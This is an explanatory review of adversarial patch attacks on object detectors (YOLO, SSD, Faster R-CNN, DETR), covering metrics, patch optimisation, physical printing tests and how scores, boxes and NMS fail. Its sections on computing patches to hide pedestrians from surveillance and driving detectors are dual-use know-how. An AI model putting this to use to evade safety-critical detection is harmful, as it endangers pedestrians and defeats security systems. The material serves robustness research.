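# Adversarial patches against object detectors: how YOLO, SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR fail, and why they differ

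## Object detectors and adversarial patches: the basics

An object detector takes in a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangles around the objects it finds, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker has optimised in advance to make the detector miss an object, misplace it or report one that is not there. The patch covers a limited region of the image but can use any colours and contrast. The attacker can print it and wear it, carry it or stick it to a wall, without touching the camera or the computer running the detector.

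Detection failures matter because other software acts on the detector's output. A driving system uses a list of detected objects to decide whether to brake. If a pedestrian is missing from the list and no other sensor detects them, the car will not brake for that person. Similarly, a security camera that raises an alarm for every "person" box will not raise one for an intruder it fails to detect. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous vehicles, surveillance and safety-critical inspection among the uses at risk.

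Their survey also finds that most attack research has used three detector families: YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, all of which date from 2015. DETR, from 2020, works on a different principle. All four detectors compute boxes from an image in different ways, so the parts that a patch can disrupt also differ.

### What a detector outputs

Each detection consists of a box, a class label and a confidence score. The box is four numbers, such as the position of one corner plus a height and a width. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. A patch can therefore hide a person by pushing the score below the threshold, even if traces of the person remain in the network's calculations.

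The score's meaning depends on the detector's design. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which introduced YOLO, defined a box's confidence as the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by how well the box is expected to fit that object. Some detectors keep a separate objectness score, which rates whether a location contains an object of any class. Others instead add a "background" or "no object" class, which competes with classes such as "person" and "car".

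A detector has two parts, a backbone and a detection head. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids much coarser than the image, with a long list of numbers in each cell describing what lies around that spot. Engineers usually adapt a backbone from a network that has already learned to classify photographs. The detection head is everything after the backbone, and it turns the features into boxes and scores. In *SSD*, Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) report that the backbone takes about 80% of their detector's running time. The two parts are interchangeable to a degree. The same head can be used with different backbones, and SSD and Faster R-CNN have both used a backbone called VGG-16. So when a patch hurts one detector more than another, the detectors' names alone are not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the backbone or the head.

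Intersection over union (IoU) is the standard measure of how well two boxes match, both within detectors and in evaluating them. It is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 120 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 40 × 120 = 4,800 pixels and the boxes together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200 pixels, so the IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67. If the error grows to 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 3,600 / 8,400, or about 0.43.

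Most detection heads produce several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

### One street photograph, four detectors

Take a photograph of a street with a pedestrian at a crossing, a car behind her and a traffic light above.

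YOLO ("You Only Look Once") makes all its predictions in a single pass. The original version resizes the photograph to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, which gives 98 boxes. The cell that contains the centre of the pedestrian has to detect her, and cells over empty pavement should return a confidence near zero. A later version, YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), predicts on three grids of different fineness, with three boxes per cell. Each box has its own objectness score and class scores. Grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells give 10,647 boxes, the count given in *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks against NMS. The threshold removes nearly all of them, and NMS removes the duplicates among the rest.

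SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) also predicts everything in one pass, using six feature maps that get progressively smaller, down to a single cell. Each cell has four or six default boxes, which are rectangles of preset size and shape. A 300 × 300 image has 8,732 default boxes in total. For each box, the head outputs a score for every class and four corrections that fit the rectangle to the object. The pedestrian matches tall, narrow default boxes on a map of suitable scale, while the small traffic light matches boxes on a finer map. During training, every default box whose IoU with a true object exceeds 0.5 counts as a match, so the network learns to give several boxes high scores for the same pedestrian. If a patch suppresses only the highest-scoring of these boxes, the next highest replaces it in the output.

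Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. On a typical image of 1000 × 600 pixels, it starts with about 20,000 reference boxes, called anchors, with nine at each position of a roughly 60 × 40 grid. A small network, the region proposal network, adjusts each anchor's outline and gives it an objectness score, which doesn't distinguish the pedestrian from the car. NMS cuts the adjusted boxes to about 2,000 region proposals, and at test time the best 300 go on to the second stage. That stage gathers the features inside each proposal, assigns a class and adjusts the box again, and then NMS removes duplicates. A patch could therefore hide the pedestrian either by keeping her out of the proposals or by making the second stage classify her as background.

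DETR (Detection Transformer) has neither anchors nor default boxes. In the original design, from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), the backbone shrinks the photograph to a grid with one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then lets every cell draw information from every other cell through a mechanism called attention. The transformer's second half uses 100 object queries, learned slots that each produce either a box with a class or "no object". On the street photograph, three slots should return the pedestrian, the car and the light, and the other 97 should return "no object". Training matches each true object to exactly one slot and teaches the rest to predict "no object", so the network learns to avoid duplicates and doesn't need NMS. When Carion and colleagues added NMS after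 the final layers, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes. The number of slots also limits how many objects DETR can report at once, as *MDETR* (2021), a later extension, points out.

| Detector | Candidates per image | NMS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO (2015) | 98 boxes | Yes, worth 2–3 points of accuracy |
| YOLOv3 (2018) | 10,647 boxes | Yes |
| YOLO26 (2026), default head | At most 300 detections | No |
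| YOLO26 (2026), optional head | 8,400 boxes | Yes |
| SSD, 300 × 300 input | 8,732 default boxes | Yes |
| SSD, 512 × 512 input | 24,564 default boxes | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | About 20,000 anchors, then about 2,000 proposals, then up to 300 | Yes, in both stages |
| DETR | 100 object queries | No |

The rows for YOLO26 show that some YOLO detectors, like DETR, no longer need NMS. *YOLOv10* (2024) introduced a way to train YOLO with a second head that matches one prediction to each object, as DETR does. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, made such a head the default and kept the older, denser kind as a slightly more accurate option. Most of the patch studies predate this change and tested YOLO versions that rely on NMS.

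Most of SSD's 8,732 boxes lie nowhere near the pedestrian, and the few that are close all draw on the same features, so one patch can lower their scores together. A higher box count therefore doesn't mean a patch has more to suppress, and the middle column shouldn't be read as a ranking of how hard each detector is to fool.

### How researchers score detectors and attacks

To grade a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones. A detection usually counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. By that rule, the pedestrian's box that was 10 pixels off passes and the one that was 20 pixels off fails, even though the detector produced a box for her.

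Average precision (AP) summarizes performance on one class, such as "person". The evaluator sorts all detections of that class across the test set by confidence and works down the list. At each step it calculates precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all real people found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. AP50 is AP with the IoU requirement set at 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes, and often also over a series of IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers use these terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over IoU requirements, which Carion and colleagues call "AP".

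The choice of metric can change a comparison substantially. In figures that Redmon and Farhadi compiled, YOLOv3 led a version of SSD by 7.5 points on AP50 (57.9 against 50.4) but by only 1.8 points on AP averaged over IoU thresholds (33.0 against 31.2). They attribute this to YOLOv3 finding objects well but drawing its boxes loosely.

They also object to mAP itself, because only the order of the scores within each class affects it. This is a weakness for patch research. If a patch cuts every person's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and no false detection overtakes a true one, AP does not change, even though a camera with its threshold at 0.5 would miss everyone.

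Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of detections, or of some detection metric, that the attack destroys. It has no agreed definition, so a reported ASR means little unless the definition is given too. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues describe counts as a success only when it removes every box in an image. In an invented example, a detector finds both people in each of 100 photographs. With a patch in the scene, it misses one person in 80 of the photographs, both in 10, and neither in the last 10. The ASR is 50% if it measures the share of detections removed (100 of 200), but 10% if it measures the share of images in which every box is gone.

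### Patches and the attacks that use them

The idea of a trained patch came from work on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits it to Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They showed a classifier a photograph of a banana on a table, which it labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch was universal, meaning that it also worked in scenes it had not been computed for. A detector poses a different problem because it can output several boxes for one picture, each with its own label, so a sticker that produces a convincing "toaster" box can leave the "banana" box unchanged.

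Adversarial patches differ from whole-image perturbations, an older kind of attack with which they are easily confused. In a whole-image perturbation, the attacker changes every pixel, but so slightly that a person looking at the picture notices nothing. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one region without limit but leaves most of the image untouched. The patch is usually conspicuous, but it can be a physical object placed in front of the camera, whereas a whole-image perturbation normally requires access to the image file. Results from one kind of attack do not automatically apply to the other, so a detector that withstands faint noise may still fail against a printed patch.

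Patch attacks on detectors have different goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, typically by lowering the confidence or objectness of every box around it. An appearing attack raises scores until the detector reports an object that does not exist. Nguyen and colleagues call these "object vanishing" and "object fabrication" in their survey. Other attacks change an object's label, or create so many boxes that NMS slows the detector down.

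Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target detector, including its internal weights, and can calculate which change to each pixel of the patch would lower the score most. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on one detector and tries it on another, which tends to be harder. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that detectors with different training may rely on different features, and they note that computing the attack on several detectors at once improves its chances against an unseen one. Transfer also depends on how much the second detector differs from the first. It may be the same detector with a new backbone, the same detector trained on other images, or a different design.

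A white-box attack shows how much a detector's performance can drop when someone targets it specifically. If a transferred patch does little damage, the detector may be robust, or it may just be unlike the detector on which the attacker computed the patch. So when a study computes its patches on YOLO and finds Faster R-CNN or DETR less affected, that result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

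### The usual test sets

Three image datasets recur in this research. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, and its 2007 edition has 4,952 test images. COCO is larger and more crowded. It has 80 classes, and its 2017 edition has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. Each image has about seven labelled objects on average, and a single training image has up to 63. INRIA Person contains photographs of pedestrians and has only one class, so it suits attacks that hide people from detectors.

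Nguyen and colleagues warn against comparing attacks by their published figures alone, because studies differ in their detectors, their metrics, the images they select and whether they attack all classes or one. The number of classes attacked can outweigh the other differences. Suppose a detector has an AP of 80% on people, and a patch hides every person without affecting the detection of other objects. The score would drop by 80 points on INRIA Person, but mAP would drop by only one point on COCO, where "person" is one of 80 classes.

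## How a patch is computed and what printing does to it

An attacker computes a patch with the same kind of algorithm used to train a detector. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the detector's scores.

### The optimisation loop

A procedure that later studies still follow comes from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, who set out to hide people from YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO. They began with a square of random pixels and ran YOLOv2 over photographs from INRIA Person to find the people in them. Then they repeated four steps:

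1. Paste the current patch onto each person, at a fixed position relative to the person's box, after randomly changing its angle (by up to 20 degrees either way), size, brightness and contrast and adding some noise.
2. Run the detector on a batch of these photographs and read its scores.
3. Calculate the gradient, which tells the attacker, for every pixel of the patch, how a small change would raise or lower the scores.
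4. Shift each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the scores, then start again with other photographs and other random changes.

The third step works backwards from the scores through every layer of the network, then through the rotating, brightening and pasting, to the patch, so each of these operations must have a usable gradient. The attacker also needs the detector's weights, which makes this a white-box attack on the detector used in the loop.

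Because the detector supplies the boxes, nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could use footage from the camera they want to evade. Thys and colleagues expected this to give a stronger patch for that scene, but they didn't test it.

In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) used a similar loop to compute ten patches for each of 28 detectors. They rotated the patches by up to 30 degrees and added perspective distortion and random colour shifts. Each patch took 100 passes through the training photographs.

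### The objective, term by term

The loop minimises a single number. In slightly simplified notation, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the problem as finding the patch δ that minimises

E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ) ) ] + λ · TV(δ)

Here x is a photograph, t is a random transformation such as rotation or resizing, and A pastes the transformed patch into the photograph. The detector f processes the result, and the target term L converts its output to a single number that is high when the detector still finds the object. The expectation E averages over photographs and transformations. TV measures the patch's roughness, and λ sets the weight of this term.

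*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation. Attack images computed for one exact view often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, so this method optimises the average result over a range of views. The average can't be calculated exactly, so each step estimates its gradient from a few randomly drawn transformations.

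Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier, using a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. The transformations simulated during optimisation included camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors. The turtle's subtle pattern covered its whole surface, so it is not a patch in the sense used here, but patch researchers adopted the method. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

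A patch can already use any colour, so its maker has to give up some effectiveness to make it work on many images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They computed a separate patch for each of 24 simulated aerial images of vehicles. All 24 attacks succeeded, and on average the model lost 47% of the vehicle pixels that the patch didn't cover. A single patch computed on 855 other images succeeded on 58% of the 24 and removed only 6.5% of the uncovered vehicle pixels. The separate patches were also computed without random transformations, which made the attack easier. It is therefore hard to judge a picture of a patch hiding a vehicle without knowing how many images the patch had to work on.

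**Smoothness.** The TV term stands for total variation. Thys and colleagues calculate it by comparing each pixel p(i,j) with its neighbours below and to the right:

TV = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² )

A patch of one plain colour scores zero. In a fine black-and-white checkerboard, with black as 0 and white as 1, every interior pixel adds √2, the largest possible amount. The penalty discourages such patterns because a distant camera blurs them. Shrestha and colleagues consider a patch two metres wide, with 256 coloured elements along each side, seen from the air by a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 cm of ground. The patch is about 36 pixels wide in the image, so each pixel blends roughly seven elements in each direction, and any finer pattern is lost before the image reaches the detector.

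**Printability.** Thys and colleagues add a third term, the non-printability score, which they took from earlier work on printed glasses that fool face recognition:

NPS = Σ over patch pixels p of the smallest |p − c| among printable colours c

The printability term penalises each pixel by its distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, so the score is zero if every colour in the patch is on the list. The attacker must weight this term and the smoothness term against the target term, and Thys and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error. Many attacks leave printability out. Zheng and colleagues include no such term in their objective, and Bayer and colleagues only keep the pixel values within the valid range.

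### The target term depends on the detection head

YOLOv2 gives each box both an objectness score and class scores, so Thys and colleagues could target either or both. They computed one patch to lower the highest objectness score, one to lower the "person" score and one to lower the product of the two. They counted how many of YOLOv2's original detections remained with each patch at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

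| Patch on each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% because YOLOv2's own output served as the correct answer. The class-score patch did only about ten points better than random noise. Lowering the "person" score tended to raise the score of some other class. One of the patches that used the class score came to look like a teddy bear to people, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) leaves class scores out of its attacks on aircraft detection for the same reason.

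Attackers often don't have this choice with newer detectors. In the study by Bayer and colleagues, only the YOLOv7 models had an objectness score to attack. YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR, have only class scores, so the attack lowers the highest one. YOLOv10 has two heads, so the attack adds the highest class score from each head and lowers the sum.

| Study | Detector | What the attack lowers |
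|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Highest objectness, highest class score or their product |
| Bayer and colleagues | YOLOv7 | Highest objectness |
| Bayer and colleagues | YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR | Highest class score |
| Bayer and colleagues | YOLOv10 | Highest class score of one head plus highest class score of the other |

This complicates comparisons between detectors. Even when a study computes a separate patch for each model using the same photographs and number of steps, the attacks optimize different quantities. A detector could appear robust because the quantity chosen for its attack was a poor target.

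### Why attackers read the scores early

Bayer and colleagues read all these scores before the detector's last two operations, the sigmoid and NMS. They don't explain why, but the mathematics suggests a reason for avoiding each operation.

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Its slope at an output of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The gradient that reaches the patch is therefore about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99, so it is weakest for the confident detections that the attacker most needs to remove. Using the score before the sigmoid avoids this problem and doesn't change which box scores highest, because the sigmoid preserves order.

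Using raw scores instead of probabilities seems to help on some models but not others. Shrestha and colleagues found no benefit on one segmentation model, where the attack succeeded on 14.7% of vehicles with probabilities and 13.6% with raw scores. On another model, with a Swin transformer backbone, the original attack failed to converge, and its patch beat an unoptimised design of the same size by only 0.2 percentage points. After they switched to raw scores and changed how the optimiser chose ink colours, the margin rose to 5.6 points. They point out that the 0.2-point result could have been mistaken for evidence that Swin's form of attention gives immunity, when the optimiser had failed. The same mistake is possible whenever a study reports that a white-box patch had little effect on a transformer-based detector such as DETR.

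NMS causes a different problem, because the boxes it deletes contribute no gradient. This hardly matters when an attack targets only the highest score, since NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box. However, detectors usually discard low-confidence boxes at the same stage. Once every box had fallen below the threshold, the optimiser would have no scores left to lower, and the patch would have no safety margin for bad lighting or an awkward angle. NMS matters more when an attack targets an average score. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* averages objectness over the boxes that remain after NMS. This leaves out the deleted duplicates, although any of them could replace a box that the patch suppresses.

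Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, build NMS into the objective instead. They lower the mean confidence of all "person" boxes above a threshold and add two penalties, one that grows when confident boxes overlap the real person and one that grows when they overlap one another. NMS deletes a box abruptly once its overlap passes a limit. This jump gives no gradient, so they replace it with the smooth curve log(1 + eᵘ), where u is the overlap minus the limit. According to Yan and colleagues, the second penalty either scatters the boxes or makes them delete each other. Because the penalty rises with overlap, the formula can only encourage scattering. The extra terms still seem to help, since removing any one of the three terms weakened the patch against YOLOv5.

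### Printed patches in front of a camera

Simulated rotations and brightness changes only approximate what happens to a sheet of paper in a real scene. Thys and colleagues printed their patch about 40 cm wide and filmed people holding it. They report that it generally worked well when held in the right place. They give no success rate, but later studies provide figures.

For a benchmark of defences, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The detector's AP on people rose from about 60% to 85% as the distance increased. People usually become harder to detect as they get farther away, so the rise suggests that the patch was losing its effect. The attacks also weakened in brighter light. They were most effective near frontal view, with AP 30–50% lower within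 about 30 degrees of it than at other angles. The angle figure comes from detectors with a defence running, and there were only 18 frames per patch. The distance trend is more useful because it implies that a patch that hides someone at close range may fail farther away.

Yan and colleagues tested a 24 cm patch much closer to the camera. Volunteers wore it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. Most surveillance cameras are farther away than that, so the test gives little evidence of how the patch would work against them.

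In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh of Graz University of Technology asked whether digital tests predict physical ones. They set up a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They added a printed patch computed for YOLOv3, a type meant to suppress detections without covering the objects. They then changed one condition at a time, both in the room and by editing images.

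The patch's angle and size had fairly similar effects in edited images and in print. In both settings, the patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a crooked picture on a wall. Larger patches disrupted detection more. The effect was consistently stronger in the edited images.

Digital colour changes did not reproduce the effect of real coloured light on a patch. When Schack and colleagues lit a room with a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 with the patch in view. They then trained a small network to find the digital colour change that best imitated the lamp. In images edited this way, mAP was only 0.14, so the digital test made the patch look far more damaging than it was. The patch also failed in a band of blue to purple light in the room, whereas the edited images showed only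 a slight disturbance, at different hues.

Digital and printed patches also responded differently to brightness. The digital patch worked at every brightness tested. The printed one stopped working once the image became so bright that parts of it turned pure white, and mAP returned to its no-patch level. The researchers had fixed the camera's exposure time to produce this effect, so a camera that adjusts its own exposure would lose the pattern less easily. Darkening the room made little difference.

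The best position for a patch can also change once it is printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 model trained to find cars from above. In edited images, strips laid around the car cut its objectness by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. They then printed both and filmed real cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. In two comparisons on stationary cars in sunlight, the roof patch cut average objectness by 75% and 71%, while the strips cut it by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof patch staying visible more consistently.

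The reversal depends partly on the metric, though. By mAP, the roof patch was already slightly more effective than the strips in the edited images, cutting the score from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips cut it to 7.5%. Their finding that simulating rain, snow and fog during optimisation doesn't help also depends partly on the metric. Patches computed with simulated weather reduced objectness less in all six comparisons but left a lower mAP in all six, and mAP is closer to what a user of the detector would notice.

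### What the printer contributes

Thys and colleagues and many others penalise unprintable colours, but the list of printable colours is usually generic. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches meant to make a detector report a stop sign failed, and the detector's confidence in the false sign stayed below 0.5. The paper attributes the failure to the penalty, which it says weakened the attack by restricting the patches to printable colours.

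Shrestha and colleagues tested that explanation more directly. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then computed two patches with settings that differed only in the available colours. One patch used an evenly spaced digital palette, and the other used only colours the printer had reproduced. They repeated each computation three times and tested the results in simulation on seven segmentation models and four detectors.

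Restricting the patch to measured colours made it clearly stronger on three segmentation models, but clearly weaker on a fourth, which takes its classes from a text prompt, and on two of the detectors, FCOS and YOLOv8n. Further patches, tested on one segmentation model, ruled out the explanation that duller colours or a smaller palette had produced the gains by keeping the optimiser away from patterns that a camera would lose anyway. Three palettes with the same number of colours and the same lightness and vividness, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Which colours a printer can produce evidently matters, and a generic printability score can't capture that.

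Shrestha and colleagues compared every patch with an unoptimised design of the same size, and no patch beat that control by more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. The plain design accounted for about a third of the attack's apparent success on Faster R-CNN and as much as nine tenths on FCOS. Weak results are unsurprising here, because the patches had to stay close to an ordinary-looking design, a much tighter limit than most attackers accept. But the control also matters in Woo and Lee's edited images, where a patch of random pixels on the roof cut mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, which is 36 of the 50 points that the optimised patch removed. Without such a control, a study can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the car.

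Shrestha and colleagues also printed the patch with measured colours, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match the simulated flights. The attack failed in all 21 photographs within the simulated range of heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, which is above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. The experiment therefore can't show whether printing weakened the patch.

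## How confidence scores and bounding boxes fail

A patch can lower a real object's score below the threshold, shift its box off the object, or change its label. It can also make the detector report objects that aren't there, or cause NMS to delete a good box or keep too many boxes.

These failures affect precision and recall differently. In a hypothetical test with 100 people, a detector finds 90 of them and reports 10 false "person" boxes, so precision and recall are both 90%. The table shows the result for the class "person" if each failure happens 30 times.

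| Failure (30 times) | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Score falls below the threshold | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% |
| Box drifts below IoU 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Label changes to another class | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% |
| False "person" box appears | 90 | 40 | 69% | 90% |
| NMS deletes a good box | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% |
| NMS keeps a duplicate | 90 | 40 | 69% | 90% |

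Duplicates count as false because the usual scoring rules credit only one box per object. Changed labels also add 30 false boxes to some other class, which a test that scores only people would not count. Since several rows are identical, you can't tell from precision and recall alone which output failed.

### The score falls below the threshold

Suppose a detector has three overlapping boxes that all fit one person well, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77, and the threshold is 0.5. Without a patch, NMS keeps the 0.91 box and deletes the other two as duplicates. If a patch lowers only the top score, say to 0.30, NMS keeps the 0.84 box and deletes the 0.77 box, so the detector still reports the person with a score of 0.84. To hide her, the attack has to push all three scores below 0.5. An attack that targets only the highest score can still do this, because once that score drops below another,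 the attack targets the new highest score.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, measured how much a printed clothing texture lowers confidence on real photographs. The texture covers about 85% of the body, far more than most patches. They ran YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, on 525 photographs with the texture and 525 without it. Mean "person" confidence was 84.30% without the texture and 39.38% with it. Confidence was below the 0.5 threshold in 392 of the 525 photographs with the texture, so the attack hid the person in about three quarters of them.

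The remaining quarter matters for a security camera, which may need only one detection to raise an alarm. In a simulated traffic scene with YOLOv2, the longest run of consecutive missed frames was typically about 11 and at most about 29. At 25 frames per second, the rate of the camera in the physical tests, 11 frames last less than half a second. Movement also weakened the attack. In real videos, YOLOv5n detected a standing wearer 8.73% of the time and a walking one 35.63%. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs hide parts of the texture and expose parts of the body that don't have it.

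### The box drifts off the object

Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 40 pixels to one side. The overlap is 60 × 200 = 12,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 12,000 = 28,000 pixels, so the IoU is 12,000 / 28,000, or 0.43. An evaluator who requires an IoU of at least 0.5 records one miss and one false alarm, even though the box covers 60% of the person.

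If a predicted box is shifted sideways by s pixels from a true box 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, the IoU is (100 − s) / (100 + s), which drops below 0.5 once s exceeds 33. A vertical shift would have to exceed 67 pixels. Because pedestrians are tall and narrow, a fairly small sideways error is enough for a detection to count as a miss at the 0.5 threshold. In practice, a shifted box is often less serious than a lost detection, since a car might still brake for a misplaced pedestrian.

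Varying the required IoU shows how much of an attack's success comes from bounding boxes drifting. Huang and colleagues tested several patterns on YOLOv2 this way, including a plain white patch and the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues.

| IoU required | White patch | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.29% | 52.38% | 89.71% |
| 0.5 | 16.95% | 52.57% | 89.71% |
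| 0.7 | 42.29% | 58.10% | 91.81% |
| 0.9 | 98.86% | 96.76% | 99.43% |

At an IoU of 0.1, almost any box on the person passes, so the failures in that row are mostly lost scores or wrong labels. The success rates of the two optimised patterns barely rise between 0.1 and 0.5, so these patterns evidently defeat YOLOv2 by suppressing detections, with hardly any contribution from box drift. At 0.9, even a blank white patch counts as a success 98.86% of the time, because few detections are that precise to begin with.

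Box drift accounted for more of the failures when Huang and colleagues tested the same patterns, all computed for YOLOv2, on Faster R-CNN. The success rate of the patch by Thys and colleagues rose from 20.95% at an IoU threshold of 0.1 to 25.71% at 0.5 and 44.76% at 0.7. The white patch's rate rose only from 5.14% to 5.52% and 12.95%.

### The label changes or a false box appears

Changing an object's label can help an attacker as much as hiding the object. If a security system raises an alarm only for people, it won't report a person whose box is confidently labeled "teddy bear". But a driving system that brakes for any large object might still respond correctly.

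*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines a separate success rate for each kind of attack because their consequences differ. For mislabelling, the rate is the share of originally detected objects that end up with the attacker's chosen label. For false objects, it is the share of images that gain at least one, so an image with fifty false boxes counts the same as an image with one.

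Some hiding attacks produce false boxes by accident. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) computed a patch to lower the scores of candidate boxes that overlapped a real face with an IoU above 0.6. The patch covered about a quarter of the face's box. On the easiest part of their test set, with a threshold of 0.99, it cut recall from 73.4% to 2.7% and precision from 99.0% to 2.7%. Precision fell because the patch had come to look like a face and the detector reported it as one. This happened whatever image the optimisation started from, including a lemon and a parachute. An unoptimised noise patch lowered recall to 54.9% but left precision at 99.1%.

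This could happen because a box drawn tightly around the patch overlaps the whole face too little to be among the boxes whose scores the attack lowers. Nothing in the objective therefore stops that box from scoring highly. Yang and colleagues changed the attack to lower the score of every box that scored above 0.5, wherever it lay. Precision then stayed at 98.5%, but avoiding false faces made the attack much less effective at hiding real ones. Recall fell only to 25.5%, while their best variant reached 20.6%.

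Deliberate appearing attacks need a separate matching rule because a false object has no true box to compare with. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches, counts a detection as a "fooling event" if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10 and its confidence is above 0.30. The low IoU threshold allows for false boxes that extend well beyond the patch.

### NMS deletes a good box or keeps too many

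NMS can turn a small change in scores into a large error. Suppose the detector has two candidate boxes for the person whose true box is 100 pixels wide, one 10 pixels too far right with a score of 0.85 and one 40 pixels too far right with a score of 0.80. Their IoU is 70 / 130, or 0.54. If the NMS limit is 0.5, NMS keeps the more accurate box and deletes the other.

If a patch lowers the accurate box's score to 0.75, NMS keeps the inaccurate box and deletes the accurate one. The evaluator records one miss and one false alarm, although neither box has moved and both scores are well above the confidence threshold. In a crowd, NMS can also delete one person's box because it overlaps a neighbour's too much. That produces a miss without a false alarm, as in the table's NMS row.

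Other attacks make NMS keep too many boxes. *Daedalus* shrinks the boxes so that they no longer overlap enough for NMS to remove them. *Overload* (2023) describes its aim as producing many boxes to reduce mAP. Many later attacks are meant to slow the detector down, since NMS takes longer with more candidates. One of them, Phantom Sponges, is a whole-image perturbation that adds false boxes and is designed to preserve the real detections. If it works as intended, precision falls sharply while recall barely changes.

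Preserving the real detections gets harder as the number of false ones grows. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives figures for Groundswell, another digital attack. On a small YOLOv5 model, the most aggressive setting raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, and recall of the original detections fell to 18%. A gentler setting produced 13,000 candidates and kept 64% of the original detections.

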